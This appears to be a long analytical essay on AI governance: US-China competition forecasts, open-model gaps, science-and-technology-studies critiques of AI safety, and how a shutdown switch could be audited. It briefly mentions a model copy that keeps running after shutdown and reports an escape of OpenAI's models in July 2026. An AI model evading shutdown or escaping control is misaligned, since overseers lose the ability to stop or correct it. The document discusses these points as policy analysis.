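Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its chip export controls and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and democracies set the rules. In the other, the United States fails to act. Chinese models trail by only a few months, the Chinese government spreads them quickly through industry and the military, and authoritarian states shape the rules.

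Ding replied two weeks later with *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI that lists seven unfounded assumptions. One is the timetable. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's new date was 2028. Ding joked that AGI had been two years away since he entered the field in 2017. His objection to the timetable is his weakest point, because a forecast that slips by a year may still be roughly right, and progress in 2026 was very fast. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025.

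Ding makes a stronger case about what happens after a model exists. Anthropic expects a government to put a new military ability into the field in "weeks, not years". For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread much more slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. A whole army or economy would have to make the same kind of adjustment.

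Ding also rejects the assumption that China would win on adoption if its models were about as good as American ones. China has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses adopt cloud services at half the American rate. And he doubts that the world will divide into an American and a Chinese system, since the American start-up Perplexity lets its subscribers use a Chinese model.

Export controls may push China to build its own chip industry, which would make later controls useless. That drawback would matter little if AI decides the balance of power by 2028, but a great deal if AI's main effects take ten years or more. Anthropic answers that there is little sign of such an industry threatening the American lead. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in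 2027.

In a footnote, Ding cites *Racing to the Precipice* to question whether a large American lead would make AI safer. But he quotes its finding about the number of teams. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds that a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions, which supports Anthropic's position.

The best reply to Ding came in a comment under the post from a reader who admired his book. The reader objected that Ding, apart from one sentence, dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself, and so did not take seriously how much it might improve in a short time. Past technologies are a poor guide if the new one can do the engineering, training and reorganisation that made the old ones slow. The objection is strong for work that happens entirely in software. A government that obtains a model able to find security flaws can start using it the same day, and Ding concedes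 that Anthropic's worry that Chinese law might give the state first access has some validity.

The argument is weaker for anything that involves procurement or certification. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that approving a model for classified American military work can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old model to prepare operations in Iran.

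Alvin Graylin, a technology executive at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, also emphasises diffusion but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Ding. He thinks China is ahead in it. Developers around the world have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 variants, and China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots. That figure is awkward for Ding, who had named robots as a technology that China would struggle to spread. China has a huge manufacturing sector, but its share of new robots is still well above its share of world manufacturing, which is roughly 30 per cent. The two men are partly measuring different things. China seems good at spreading AI among consumers, software developers and large factories, and slower with the business software on which offices and small companies depend. (Graylin spent decades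 building technology businesses in China for American companies, an industry that would benefit from looser controls.)

### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

Two widely read works gave a larger public a very different picture of China. One was a book-length essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher with roots in effective altruism, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that whoever leads in superintelligence will dominate everyone else militarily. It draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition, which Aschenbrenner puts 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems doing research to compress that much progress into a few years, so a lead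 of one to three years could be just as decisive.

In 2024 Chinese models were second-tier at best. Aschenbrenner expected this to change when the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up" to AGI, and saw two ways for China to catch up. It could build faster, since in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the entire United States had. It could also steal American methods, because security at the laboratories was poor, and he predicted that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months unless it improved. He thought a safety treaty between two close rivals was fanciful. He argued that the United States should first secure a lead of perhaps two years and then offer China a deal modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

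*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) told a similar story month by month. In the scenario, China "wakes up" in mid-2026, when it has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power and its best company is about six months behind the leading American one. The General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, begins to nationalise AI research. Over the following year the best researchers join a single collective, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to one site beside a nuclear power station. Chinese spies plan to steal the weights of the leading American model.

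Both forecasts acknowledge a good deal of uncertainty. Aschenbrenner allows that the Chinese government might be incompetent or might stifle AI with regulation. A footnote to *AI 2027* lists several Chinese companies with strong AGI projects and explains that the scenario follows one fictional company to avoid singling out any of them. But in both plots, the decisive event is that China's leadership changes its mind about AGI and a country of 1.4 billion people then acts as one.

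### Whether China is racing

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article from the spring of 2026, collects the specialists' main objections. The most important is that Chinese leaders care more about putting AI to use than about building AGI. Their broadest AI plan, the AI+ Initiative of 2025, aims to get AI into factories, hospitals and public services, with a target of 70 per cent use of certain AI products by 2027. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, says the party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. China's chief planning agency compares AI to steam engines and electricity. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises to explore ways to develop "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term suggests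 wide usefulness more than a machine that surpasses people.

The second objection is that the Chinese government has not acted as if it believed in a race to AGI. A state that did would gather its scarce chips in one place, and by the spring of 2026 there had been no concerted effort to do so. The leading companies mostly compete with one another. Graylin points out that neither the Chinese nor the American government had much idea what DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model startled American investors in January 2025, was working on. Moonshot, another Chinese company, let anyone download its best model in November 2026, which a secret national project would be unlikely to do.

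Aschenbrenner's treaty offer, the talk of an "AGI Manhattan Project" and the many "Sputnik moments" all put China in the place of the Cold War Soviet Union. But Americans and Soviets did not use the same engineering tools or invest in each other's companies, as Americans and Chinese do. In a 2021 survey of computer vision researchers and students in China, only about 3 per cent said they would use Chinese software frameworks instead of the American ones. In 2018 a South African company owned a third of Tencent. Ding's Soviet comparison is narrower and works better, because he uses it only to show that a country can lead in science and still fail to apply it.

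These objections rest mostly on published plans and public debate, which are censored in China. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that many Chinese-language reports on the scenario left out the race with America and softened or deleted its passages on Chinese espionage. The absence of a race from official documents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a country with a free press. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. Chinese developers spend far less on it than American ones, but they can't buy enough advanced chips, so their lower spending may not mean that they want AGI less.

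Whether China and the United States are racing on AI depends on what "racing" means. The journalist Garrison Lovely suggests a workable test, which is whether a government has taken a dramatic step such as combining large amounts of computing power in a project that it owns or hires. By that standard, neither country had started racing by early 2026, although some American companies certainly had.

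The belief in a race still had consequences. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. WIRED traced the preparation of those rules to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had once worked at FHI. Companies later used the same story for other purposes, as when a campaign against SB 1047 warned that the bill would let China take the lead in AI. In Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant told Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, that American talk of a race made it harder to argue for safety rules inside China.

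Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and also paid for some of the think tanks that the article criticises. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the researchers behind the article, worked at FHI and then helped to build the Cambridge centre where Avin and Belfield worked. He calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The early field produced some of the strongest critics of this idea as well as some of the people who spread it.

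### How Chinese AI policy is made

Specialists can also describe how particular Chinese rules came about, and few of those rules began with the party leader. In 2020 a Chinese magazine reported on delivery drivers whose apps set impossible deadlines. Public anger followed, and rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 require companies to protect such workers. Ding calls this one of the most important turning points in the Chinese debate, though foreigners almost never mention it.

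In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, published draft rules for chatbots and similar products. The draft would have made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data, and some American commentators thought it would cripple Chinese AI. Ding predicted that the regulator would soften the draft, as it had with an earlier rule on storing data in China, and three months later it did. Under the final version, companies must take effective measures to improve the quality of their data, and systems not offered to the public are exempt. Six other government bodies also signed the rules, including the ministries for science and for industry, which have more reason than a censorship agency to care about economic growth.

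For more than a year after Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced AI, it was unclear who would speak for China among them. In 2025 Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest described for the Carnegie Endowment how a group of well-connected scholars and former officials had taken on that role, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. China's AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It does little testing of its own, and its main job so far has been to represent China abroad.

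A network suited everyone involved because no ministry or university had to give way to a rival. This structure also makes the association hard to deal with. An American official who wants to know whether a Chinese model is dangerous can talk to the association's eminent members, but they can't order a company to hand over the model. Foreigners who look for a Chinese equivalent of the British institute will either dismiss the association as a front or expect too much of it.

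Chinese companies are still not independent of the state. By early 2018, more than 35 technology companies had set up party committees, which check that the company follows the party's objectives. Graylin, who insists that the industry is not monolithic, also reports that the government has pressed laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips and makes companies ask permission to buy some American ones. The party can usually get its way on questions it cares about, but specialists object to the assumption that it has already decided every question and that all Chinese developers are carrying out its decisions.

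### When Chinese developers were dismissed

Other people made the opposite mistake and underestimated China. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, collects remarks by people concerned about AI safety who had dismissed Chinese developers. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, had said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk" from countries outside the West. A forum member had written that China lacked both the resources and the interest to compete on AGI. The post argues that many people based their support for a pause in AI development on such beliefs, because a pause is easier to defend if only a few Western companies have to stop.

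The quotations are short and second-hand, and two of the people quoted defended themselves in the comments. Leahy replied that when he spoke, two years earlier, only American companies had been stoking a race. Lovely said he had never claimed that China was not racing, only that an official American report had offered no evidence that it was. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the general opinion that Chinese laboratories were too far behind to matter was right.

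By the end of 2026 that opinion was clearly wrong. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed ones on sale. For each open model, it gave the first day a closed model had reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

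Kimi's gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By this method, the gap grows by one day every day until a better open model appears, so the result depends on the date of measurement. It also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, perhaps because some developers had tuned their models to the public questions. Laboratories also keep stronger models to themselves, and the best Chinese model may be one that outsiders cannot download.

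On any of these measures the gap is much smaller than the one and a half to two years that Ding found for GPT-3. It also hasn't followed a simple trend. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, July 2026) reported analysts' opinion that Kimi K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Raschka puts that model 95 days behind at its release, so its successor gained about a month. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) warns against assuming that China is sure to catch up, because the outcome depends more on who can earn enough from AI to pay for the next model.

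Many arguments about China confuse the government's intentions with Chinese companies' abilities. Sheehan and Ding can be right that Beijing is not racing to AGI even if Chinese companies stay only three months behind by copying, inventing and competing with each other. For someone worried about dangerous models, the companies' abilities may matter more, since a company can put a powerful model on the internet without a government strategy behind it.

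### Whose forecasts held up

Specialists on China have made mistakes of their own, and several of them are Ding's.

| Forecast | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ding, 2018: China will need a long time to catch up in AI hardware | Correct so far; a shortage of advanced chips still holds back Chinese developers |
| Ding, 2023: the draft rules on generative AI will become milder | Correct within three months |
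| Ding, 2023: censorship may push companies away from chatbots and towards business tools | Wrong; more than 100 million people a day used ByteDance's chatbot Doubao |
| Ding, 2023: China will struggle to spread industrial robots | Doubtful; China installed 54 per cent of the world's new ones |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: China can compete once its leaders mobilise for AGI | Chinese companies came close without any known mobilisation of that kind |
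| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025: the best Chinese company will be about six months behind in mid-2026 | Roughly right, though slightly too long by most measures |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025: China will begin to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | No public sign of it |

Ding also said in 2023 that open-source methods were not available to Chinese companies. Three years later Chinese companies were the world's leading publishers of open models. His mistakes have something in common. He reasoned from what Chinese institutions had done before, and he gave too little weight to how quickly private companies could change course. Aschenbrenner and the team behind *AI 2027*, who knew much less about Chinese politics, came closer on ability because they extrapolated from chips, talent and electricity. They did worse on how the state would behave, which is what area specialists study. (In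 Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the authors, China's awakening comes in early 2027, so that part of the forecast has a little time left.)

It is hard to judge whether the theft Aschenbrenner predicted has happened. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on the answers of American models, and have relied on smuggled chips. This is quite different from stealing a laboratory's secret methods. Graylin replies that most laboratories train on the answers of each other's models, and that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers.

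### Everyone else

Specialists on Africa, India and Europe have the more basic complaint that their regions hardly appear. In Aschenbrenner's chapter the rest of the world consists mainly of allies, a threatened Taiwan, dictatorships with money for data centres and rogue states that might steal a model. Anthropic's second scenario mentions the global South, broadly the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, as a market that Huawei and Alibaba might capture. Even Graylin, who rejects the idea of an arms race, treats these countries mostly as places where Chinese models are gaining users.

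Marie-Therese Png, a researcher at Oxford, argued in a 2022 paper on the global South's role in AI governance that wealthy countries and companies set the agenda and then invite others to comment on it. Png calls the result a paradox of participation, because people can be included while the arrangement that harms them continues. She proposes that experts from the global South challenge bodies that exclude them, interpret risks for their own societies and offer alternatives, including not adopting a system at all.

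Research on India shows why one country's interpretation of risks can't be applied unchanged in another. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 scholars and activists about fairness in Indian AI. Methods from the United States are usually based on the assumptions that the data describe people reasonably well and that the groups at risk are defined by race or sex. In India several members of a family may share one phone, so the data attached to a woman's number may describe her husband or son. Caste can also matter more than any category in an American test. A system could therefore meet a safety standard written in California and still fail in India.

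Png's argument is mostly about present harms and the history of colonialism, so researchers who worry about extinction may feel that it doesn't address their concerns. That objection is harder to make against Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal scholar who takes catastrophic risk seriously and leads the ILINA Program in Nairobi, which trains African researchers to work on AI safety. In 2024 he and several co-authors argued that governments in the global South should care about highly capable AI even though their countries do not build it. An engineered disease or a cyberattack on a power grid would cross borders, and states with weak hospitals and few security specialists would suffer most. These governments therefore have a strong interest in how American and Chinese companies test their models, but they currently have almost no say in it.

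Early researchers did not ignore Europe. In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of GovAI studied whether European AI rules would spread abroad, since companies often find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. The political scientist Inga Ulnicane has objected more to the framing of AI as a race, in which Europe can only be a losing contestant and its attempts to direct research towards public needs look like a handicap.

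The usual reply is that very few states build frontier AI. By Ding's 2018 figures, the United States and China had 65 per cent of the world's AI companies, and in 2026 the models at the top of Raschka's comparison all came from these two countries. If the aim is to stop the most dangerous system from being built carelessly, a deal between the two governments would achieve most of it. A conference of 190 governments would take far longer, too long for the emergency described in Dafoe's agenda.

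The reply is sound for an emergency of that kind, but less convincing for the export controls and chip inspections that many of the same people recommend. All the most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Alibaba and ByteDance now train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic. American export law does not stop this because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. An inspector would need the host government's permission to count those chips.

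## The critique from science and technology studies

Png's question about who decides which AI risks matter also arises within rich countries. Lawyers and political scientists mostly accepted the early researchers' aims but doubted that courts, legislatures or treaties would serve those aims. Scholars of science and technology studies (STS) instead ask who defined the problem, whose knowledge counted, and how guesses about the future gained enough authority for governments to act on them.

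People use the word "safety" in senses different enough to change what a law covers. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares California's SB 1047 with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint is about harm in ordinary use, such as discrimination, while SB 1047 was about mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A hiring system that rejects qualified women could comply with SB 1047 even though it causes the kind of harm the Blueprint addresses.

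Wang calls safety a "boundary object", the STS term for an idea loose enough that different groups can cooperate on it without agreeing what it means. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied the idea of safety to civil rights, jobs and biological weapons. This vagueness helps coalitions form, but eventually an official has to choose what safety tests will measure.

### How Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety

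The main STS study of the field is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Ahmed had earlier studied China's social credit system, according to Princeton CITP, the university centre where the five worked together. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group produces knowledge, decides what to believe and teaches newcomers. The term comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina, who used it to compare physicists with molecular biologists, and it is not in itself a criticism.

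In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed (2023) says that the group began in the spring of 2022 by reading the founding texts on existential risk. They then identified the research, fellowships and institutions that funders were paying for, and described what the money had produced. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that they started with the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried until his company went bankrupt in November 2022. The people they found had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Ahmed does not mention law or political science, although both were well represented among the early governance researchers.

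The study examines four sites where the community maintains itself.

**Online community-building.** A student reads *Superintelligence*, looks for people to discuss it with and finds web forums such as LessWrong. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours may then help the student find a job at an AI company. The most selective forum, the Alignment Forum, accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider expert. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), a report on a Stanford meeting where Ahmed presented the work, compares the Alignment Forum to an academic journal.

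**Forecasting.** Organisations hire forecasters to predict events such as when a model will reach a certain score on a test. Ahmed writes that when a model gets there early, some people take this as a sign that safety work is falling behind and needs more money. Forecasts therefore help to raise funds and recruit researchers as well as to inform. They also depend on who makes them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) cites a survey of 1,714 AI researchers whose median date for human-level AI was 2047, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus where 154 people gave a median of 2031. The two questions defined human-level AI differently, but the gap matters for policy because a government that expects such a system in 2031 may want emergency powers, while one that expects it in 2047 has time to pass several laws and correct them.

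**Research papers.** Ahmed told the Stanford meeting that research was the most important of the four sites. AI companies and nonprofits funded by effective altruists produce much of it, increasingly with universities. Ahmed and colleagues also studied people who work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals humans intend, and found no consensus on how to measure progress.

Prize competitions matter least, but they attract outsiders, and organisers often attach them to academic computer science conferences. The largest came from the Future Fund. Nick Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that improved the fund's basic assumptions about AI, with a panel of successful forecasters among the judges. After the bankruptcy, Beckstead, who had worked at the fund, wrote that it would probably never pay. The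 prize fits poorly with the idea of a closed culture, because the fund offered large sums to anyone who could change its mind. But a sociologist who thought the fund was asking the wrong questions would have had trouble persuading the forecasters.

### From a culture to its proposals

Ahmed worries that these habits could create an "epistemic monoculture", in which one set of ideas crowds out the others. The study supports part of this worry. Many newcomers to AI safety have no interest in effective altruism but still use forums, training programmes and grants that effective altruists set up. In Hendrix (2024, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*), Ahmed describes computer science professors who used the Future Fund's money to take a term off from teaching and thought of it as just another grant.

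The study is less useful for judging particular governance proposals. Nobody drafts laws or contracts at any of its four sites, and most of the research it covers is technical. It can help explain why many people in the field came to favour the same idea, such as monitoring large amounts of computing power. But an idea that comes from a small group of friends can still be right, and testing it requires examining chips, data centres and inspectors, as the nuclear specialists did.

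The starting point also affects the result. Researchers who begin with one funder's grants will find a network connected by money, and without a comparison it is hard to know whether AI safety is unusual. Other fields also have favourite books, dominant funders and private jargon. The special issue in which the study appeared is a small example. Jenna Burrell, one of its editors, told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed each other's papers, partly because work critical of the AI field's power had been hard to publish elsewhere.

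Published papers also suggest that the field was more varied than the word "monoculture" implies. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Much of that research dealt with practical problems in existing systems, such as their vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs. But a review of peer-reviewed papers leaves out the forums, where the culture Ahmed and colleagues describe is strongest.

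*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that Ahmed and colleagues describe the community without proposing standards for its research. It suggests some, such as publishing research materials so that outsiders can check a claim without trusting the person who made it. This would help more with experiments than with forecasts or proposed treaties, where people often disagree about assumptions that everyone can already see.

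### "AI safety on whose terms?"

The best-known STS argument about policy is a one-page editorial in the journal Science, published in July 2023 by Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the work on the AI Bill of Rights at the White House. Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argue for a sociotechnical approach, which treats a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

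1. Large language models spread quickly, and people worried about advanced AI turned to the field of AI safety for answers.
2. Companies were said to be investing heavily in that field while they cut the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Governments were following, and Britain had just put £100 million into a new taskforce. Decisions about research priorities were therefore being made at that moment.
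3. The field's main agenda was technical, and technical work cannot settle who holds companies to account or how to govern a technology that may transform society.
4. AI's dangers depend on the larger social system in which people build and use it, and the people affected have different values.
5. Therefore "only a sociotechnical approach" can limit the present and future dangers of advanced AI.

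It is hard to dispute that technical work leaves out accountability. Even a perfect method for reading a model's internal states would not determine who must pay when the model causes harm. The contrast between investment and cuts is weaker evidence, since technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time. The word "only" in the conclusion also makes engineers sound optional, but at the Stanford meeting that November, Lazar called for combining deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

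The editorial applies better to technical research than to early governance research, which FHI took up because its staff doubted that a technical method would be enough. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023), a computer scientist who worries about extinction, gives an economic reason for the same doubt. Krueger argues that each developer has too little incentive to pay for safety, because it costs money and benefits everyone. The race model had formalised a similar point ten years earlier. Lazar and Nelson's point about values is harder for the governance researchers to answer, because Dafoe admitted in his agenda that hardly anyone was working on the values institutions should serve.

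Later events in Britain show how much a definition can matter. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and settled part of the dispute that Wang describes by announcing in a press release that the institute would not focus on bias.

At the same Stanford meeting, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell made a formal argument for including more people. With Simon Zhuang, he had proved that if a system optimises for only some of the things a person cares about, it can make that person arbitrarily badly off, because it takes resources from whatever its score leaves out. The same mathematics applies if the things left out matter to somebody else. Suppose software divides 100 hours of inspectors' time between two districts, which used to get 50 hours each. If its score counts only complaints from the first district,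 every hour it moves there improves the score, until the second district has none and is worse off than it was before the software.

Valenzuela and Harding report that audience members questioned whether the proof applies to real systems, where the things different people care about are often connected. If an inspector in the first district also finds faults in a water main that serves both districts, the second may gain.

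### Three technologies that experts did not govern alone

In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (Issues in Science and Technology), the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser look at what happened when scientists tried to set the terms for earlier technologies.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. When many refused, he persuaded some journals to accept such papers but delay printing them. Soviet physicists noticed that articles on fission had become scarce, concluded that a bomb must be possible and pressed their government to act. *Racing to the Precipice* recommends secrecy about capabilities in some conditions, but has no way to represent a rival who draws conclusions from the secrecy itself. The American army took over the work in 1942, and after the war Congress made whole categories of nuclear information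 secret by default. The FBI soon investigated scientists who had lobbied, with some success, for civilian control, and they were accused of communist sympathies.

Biologists went further in the 1970s. Paul Berg and others called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in February 1975 a meeting at Asilomar in California, attended almost entirely by life scientists, proposed safety rules. People who write about AI often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves. But when the National Institutes of Health announced guidelines based on those rules in June 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing that same evening on whether Harvard and MIT should do the research at all. A review board of residents then met twice a week throughout the autumn, questioned the scientists and heard them debate each other. In February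 1977 the city adopted stricter rules than the federal ones, including regular inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

Oversight of the polygraph came late. John Larson, a police officer and student of physiology, built his version in 1921 and tried it on a real theft. A judge refused to admit a polygraph result in a murder trial the following year, and scientists repeatedly helped to keep the device out of court, but employers used it anyway. A congressional office estimated in 1983 that Americans outside the federal government took more than a million tests a year as part of hiring. Aidinoff and Kaiser see facial recognition following the same path. They don't mention that Congress eventually stepped in where courts and scientists had not stopped employers, barring most private employers from using lie detectors in 1988.

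Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing is not enough, that oversight must include people outside the research community, and that reviews must be repeated. Their cases best support the first conclusion. The nuclear case shows a risk in the second, because the outsiders who took control were generals and the FBI, and they made open debate harder. Cambridge is a more attractive example of outside oversight, but its residents were regulating laboratories in their own city, and local inspectors cannot contain an AI model once a company has published its weights.

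### An audit of a shutdown switch

Under SB 1047, outside auditors would have checked whether developers could shut down their models. The obvious test is to give the shutdown command and see whether the model stops. Oduro and Kneese, in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, describe research by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe that suggests this test would miss whether people would give the command when they needed to. Federal investigators found that the vehicles in two self-driving crashes had appropriate safety functions, but the human operators had rarely used them or had hesitated.

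A sociotechnical analysis would therefore change what the auditor has to find out.

| | Technical audit | What a sociotechnical audit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the shutdown work? | Will somebody use it in time? |
| Evidence | Repeated tests of the software | Unannounced drills, records of past alarms, interviews with night staff |
| People consulted | The developer's engineers | Operators, customers and people whom a failure or a shutdown would harm |
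| Typical fault | A copy of the model keeps running | Only a manager with a launch to protect may give the order |
| Remedy | Repair the software | Let the engineer on duty stop the model, and protect that engineer after a false alarm |

Suppose the shutdown works 99 per cent of the time, but staff would use it soon enough in only 40 per cent of emergencies. It would then prevent harm in about 40 per cent of emergencies (0.99 × 0.4). Perfecting the software would add less than half a percentage point, while doubling the share of emergencies in which staff act in time would raise the total to about 79 per cent. These figures are invented. An audit of the software alone could not show how often a company's staff would act in time.

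The new rule would cost more. Drills and interviews are harder to repeat than software tests, and auditors may disagree about them, just as health inspectors disagreed about identical restaurants. Guha and colleagues had already found too few people who could do even the technical part of an audit. It would make sense to apply the rule first to the few developers whose models could do the most damage.

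Consulting the people affected is also easier for some dangers than for others. Oduro and Kneese cite American studies of housing discrimination, in which researchers and community groups worked together, with government support, to uncover unfair treatment of Black renters and buyers. A similar arrangement would suit an audit of tenant-screening software. An auditor testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon would have to keep many details secret, although the public could still have a say in how much risk is acceptable.

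### Insiders' lists of mistakes

People in AI safety have made many of these criticisms themselves. McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them, among other things, whether the community had made any big mistakes.

| Mistake | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much abstract theory and too little evidence | 9 |
| Insularity | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
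| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into existence | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Neglect of public opinion and policy | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |

Of the eight who complained of insularity, two thought the field had dismissed AI ethics researchers too quickly, two wanted more contact with universities, and two said it undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics and one of the early figures, argued that many researchers imagine human values as a fixed list that everyone could agree on. Social scientists are more likely to think that people produce norms through their dealings with one another, and a list written today would miss how those norms change.

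The numbers are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. McLean did not choose a representative sample, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several people criticised, was available. Everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. That makes their complaints about insularity more persuasive, since critics of the whole field would have had an obvious reason to complain.

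Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives a more sympathetic explanation of how the field became closed. Academic journals are slow, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Researchers who expect dangerous AI within a few years would rather post their work on a forum and get comments the same day. But the people who comment tend to share the author's assumptions, and many depend on the same funders. Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. These commenters can quickly find an error in a proof, but they are much less likely to discover that a government agency doesn't want the job a proposal gives it, as CAIP learned by talking to the agency's staff.

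### Working before the evidence arrives

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, defended the early theoretical work in his interview with McLean, arguing that theory was the best researchers could do before there were highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. This is a good answer for technical research but a weaker one for governance, because courts, regulators and treaty organisations already existed and anyone could have studied them in 2015.

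One of Aidinoff and Kaiser's own cases supports acting early. Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause because of dangers they had imagined but nobody had observed. The risks turned out to be smaller than they feared, and the National Institutes of Health later relaxed its rules. But the scientists could not have known this in advance, so the pause was not foolish. STS scholars can accept this kind of precaution and still object when a small group decides alone what to be cautious about.

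Some critics, however, were too dismissive. Ahmed wrote in November 2023 that the British government's AI Safety Summit was concerned with a future "hundreds of years from now". But the declaration governments signed there singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and people at the Stanford meeting two weeks later observed that many in the field were worried about the next five to ten years. Ahmed also called the release of ChatGPT "a marketing stunt" in the interview with Overthink. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue with Burrell, told Hendrix that the vision of the future behind the pursuit of AGI was "so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong", and expected AI's future to be much more mundane.

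Metcalf was talking mainly about hopes of leaving biological bodies behind, which remain speculative. But AI systems kept gaining capabilities that such critics had treated as hype. In the survey of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI moved from about 2060 to 2047 in a year. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 was the kind of event that many people had considered science fiction. Scholars who study how forecasts gain authority also need a way to recognise when a forecast is right.

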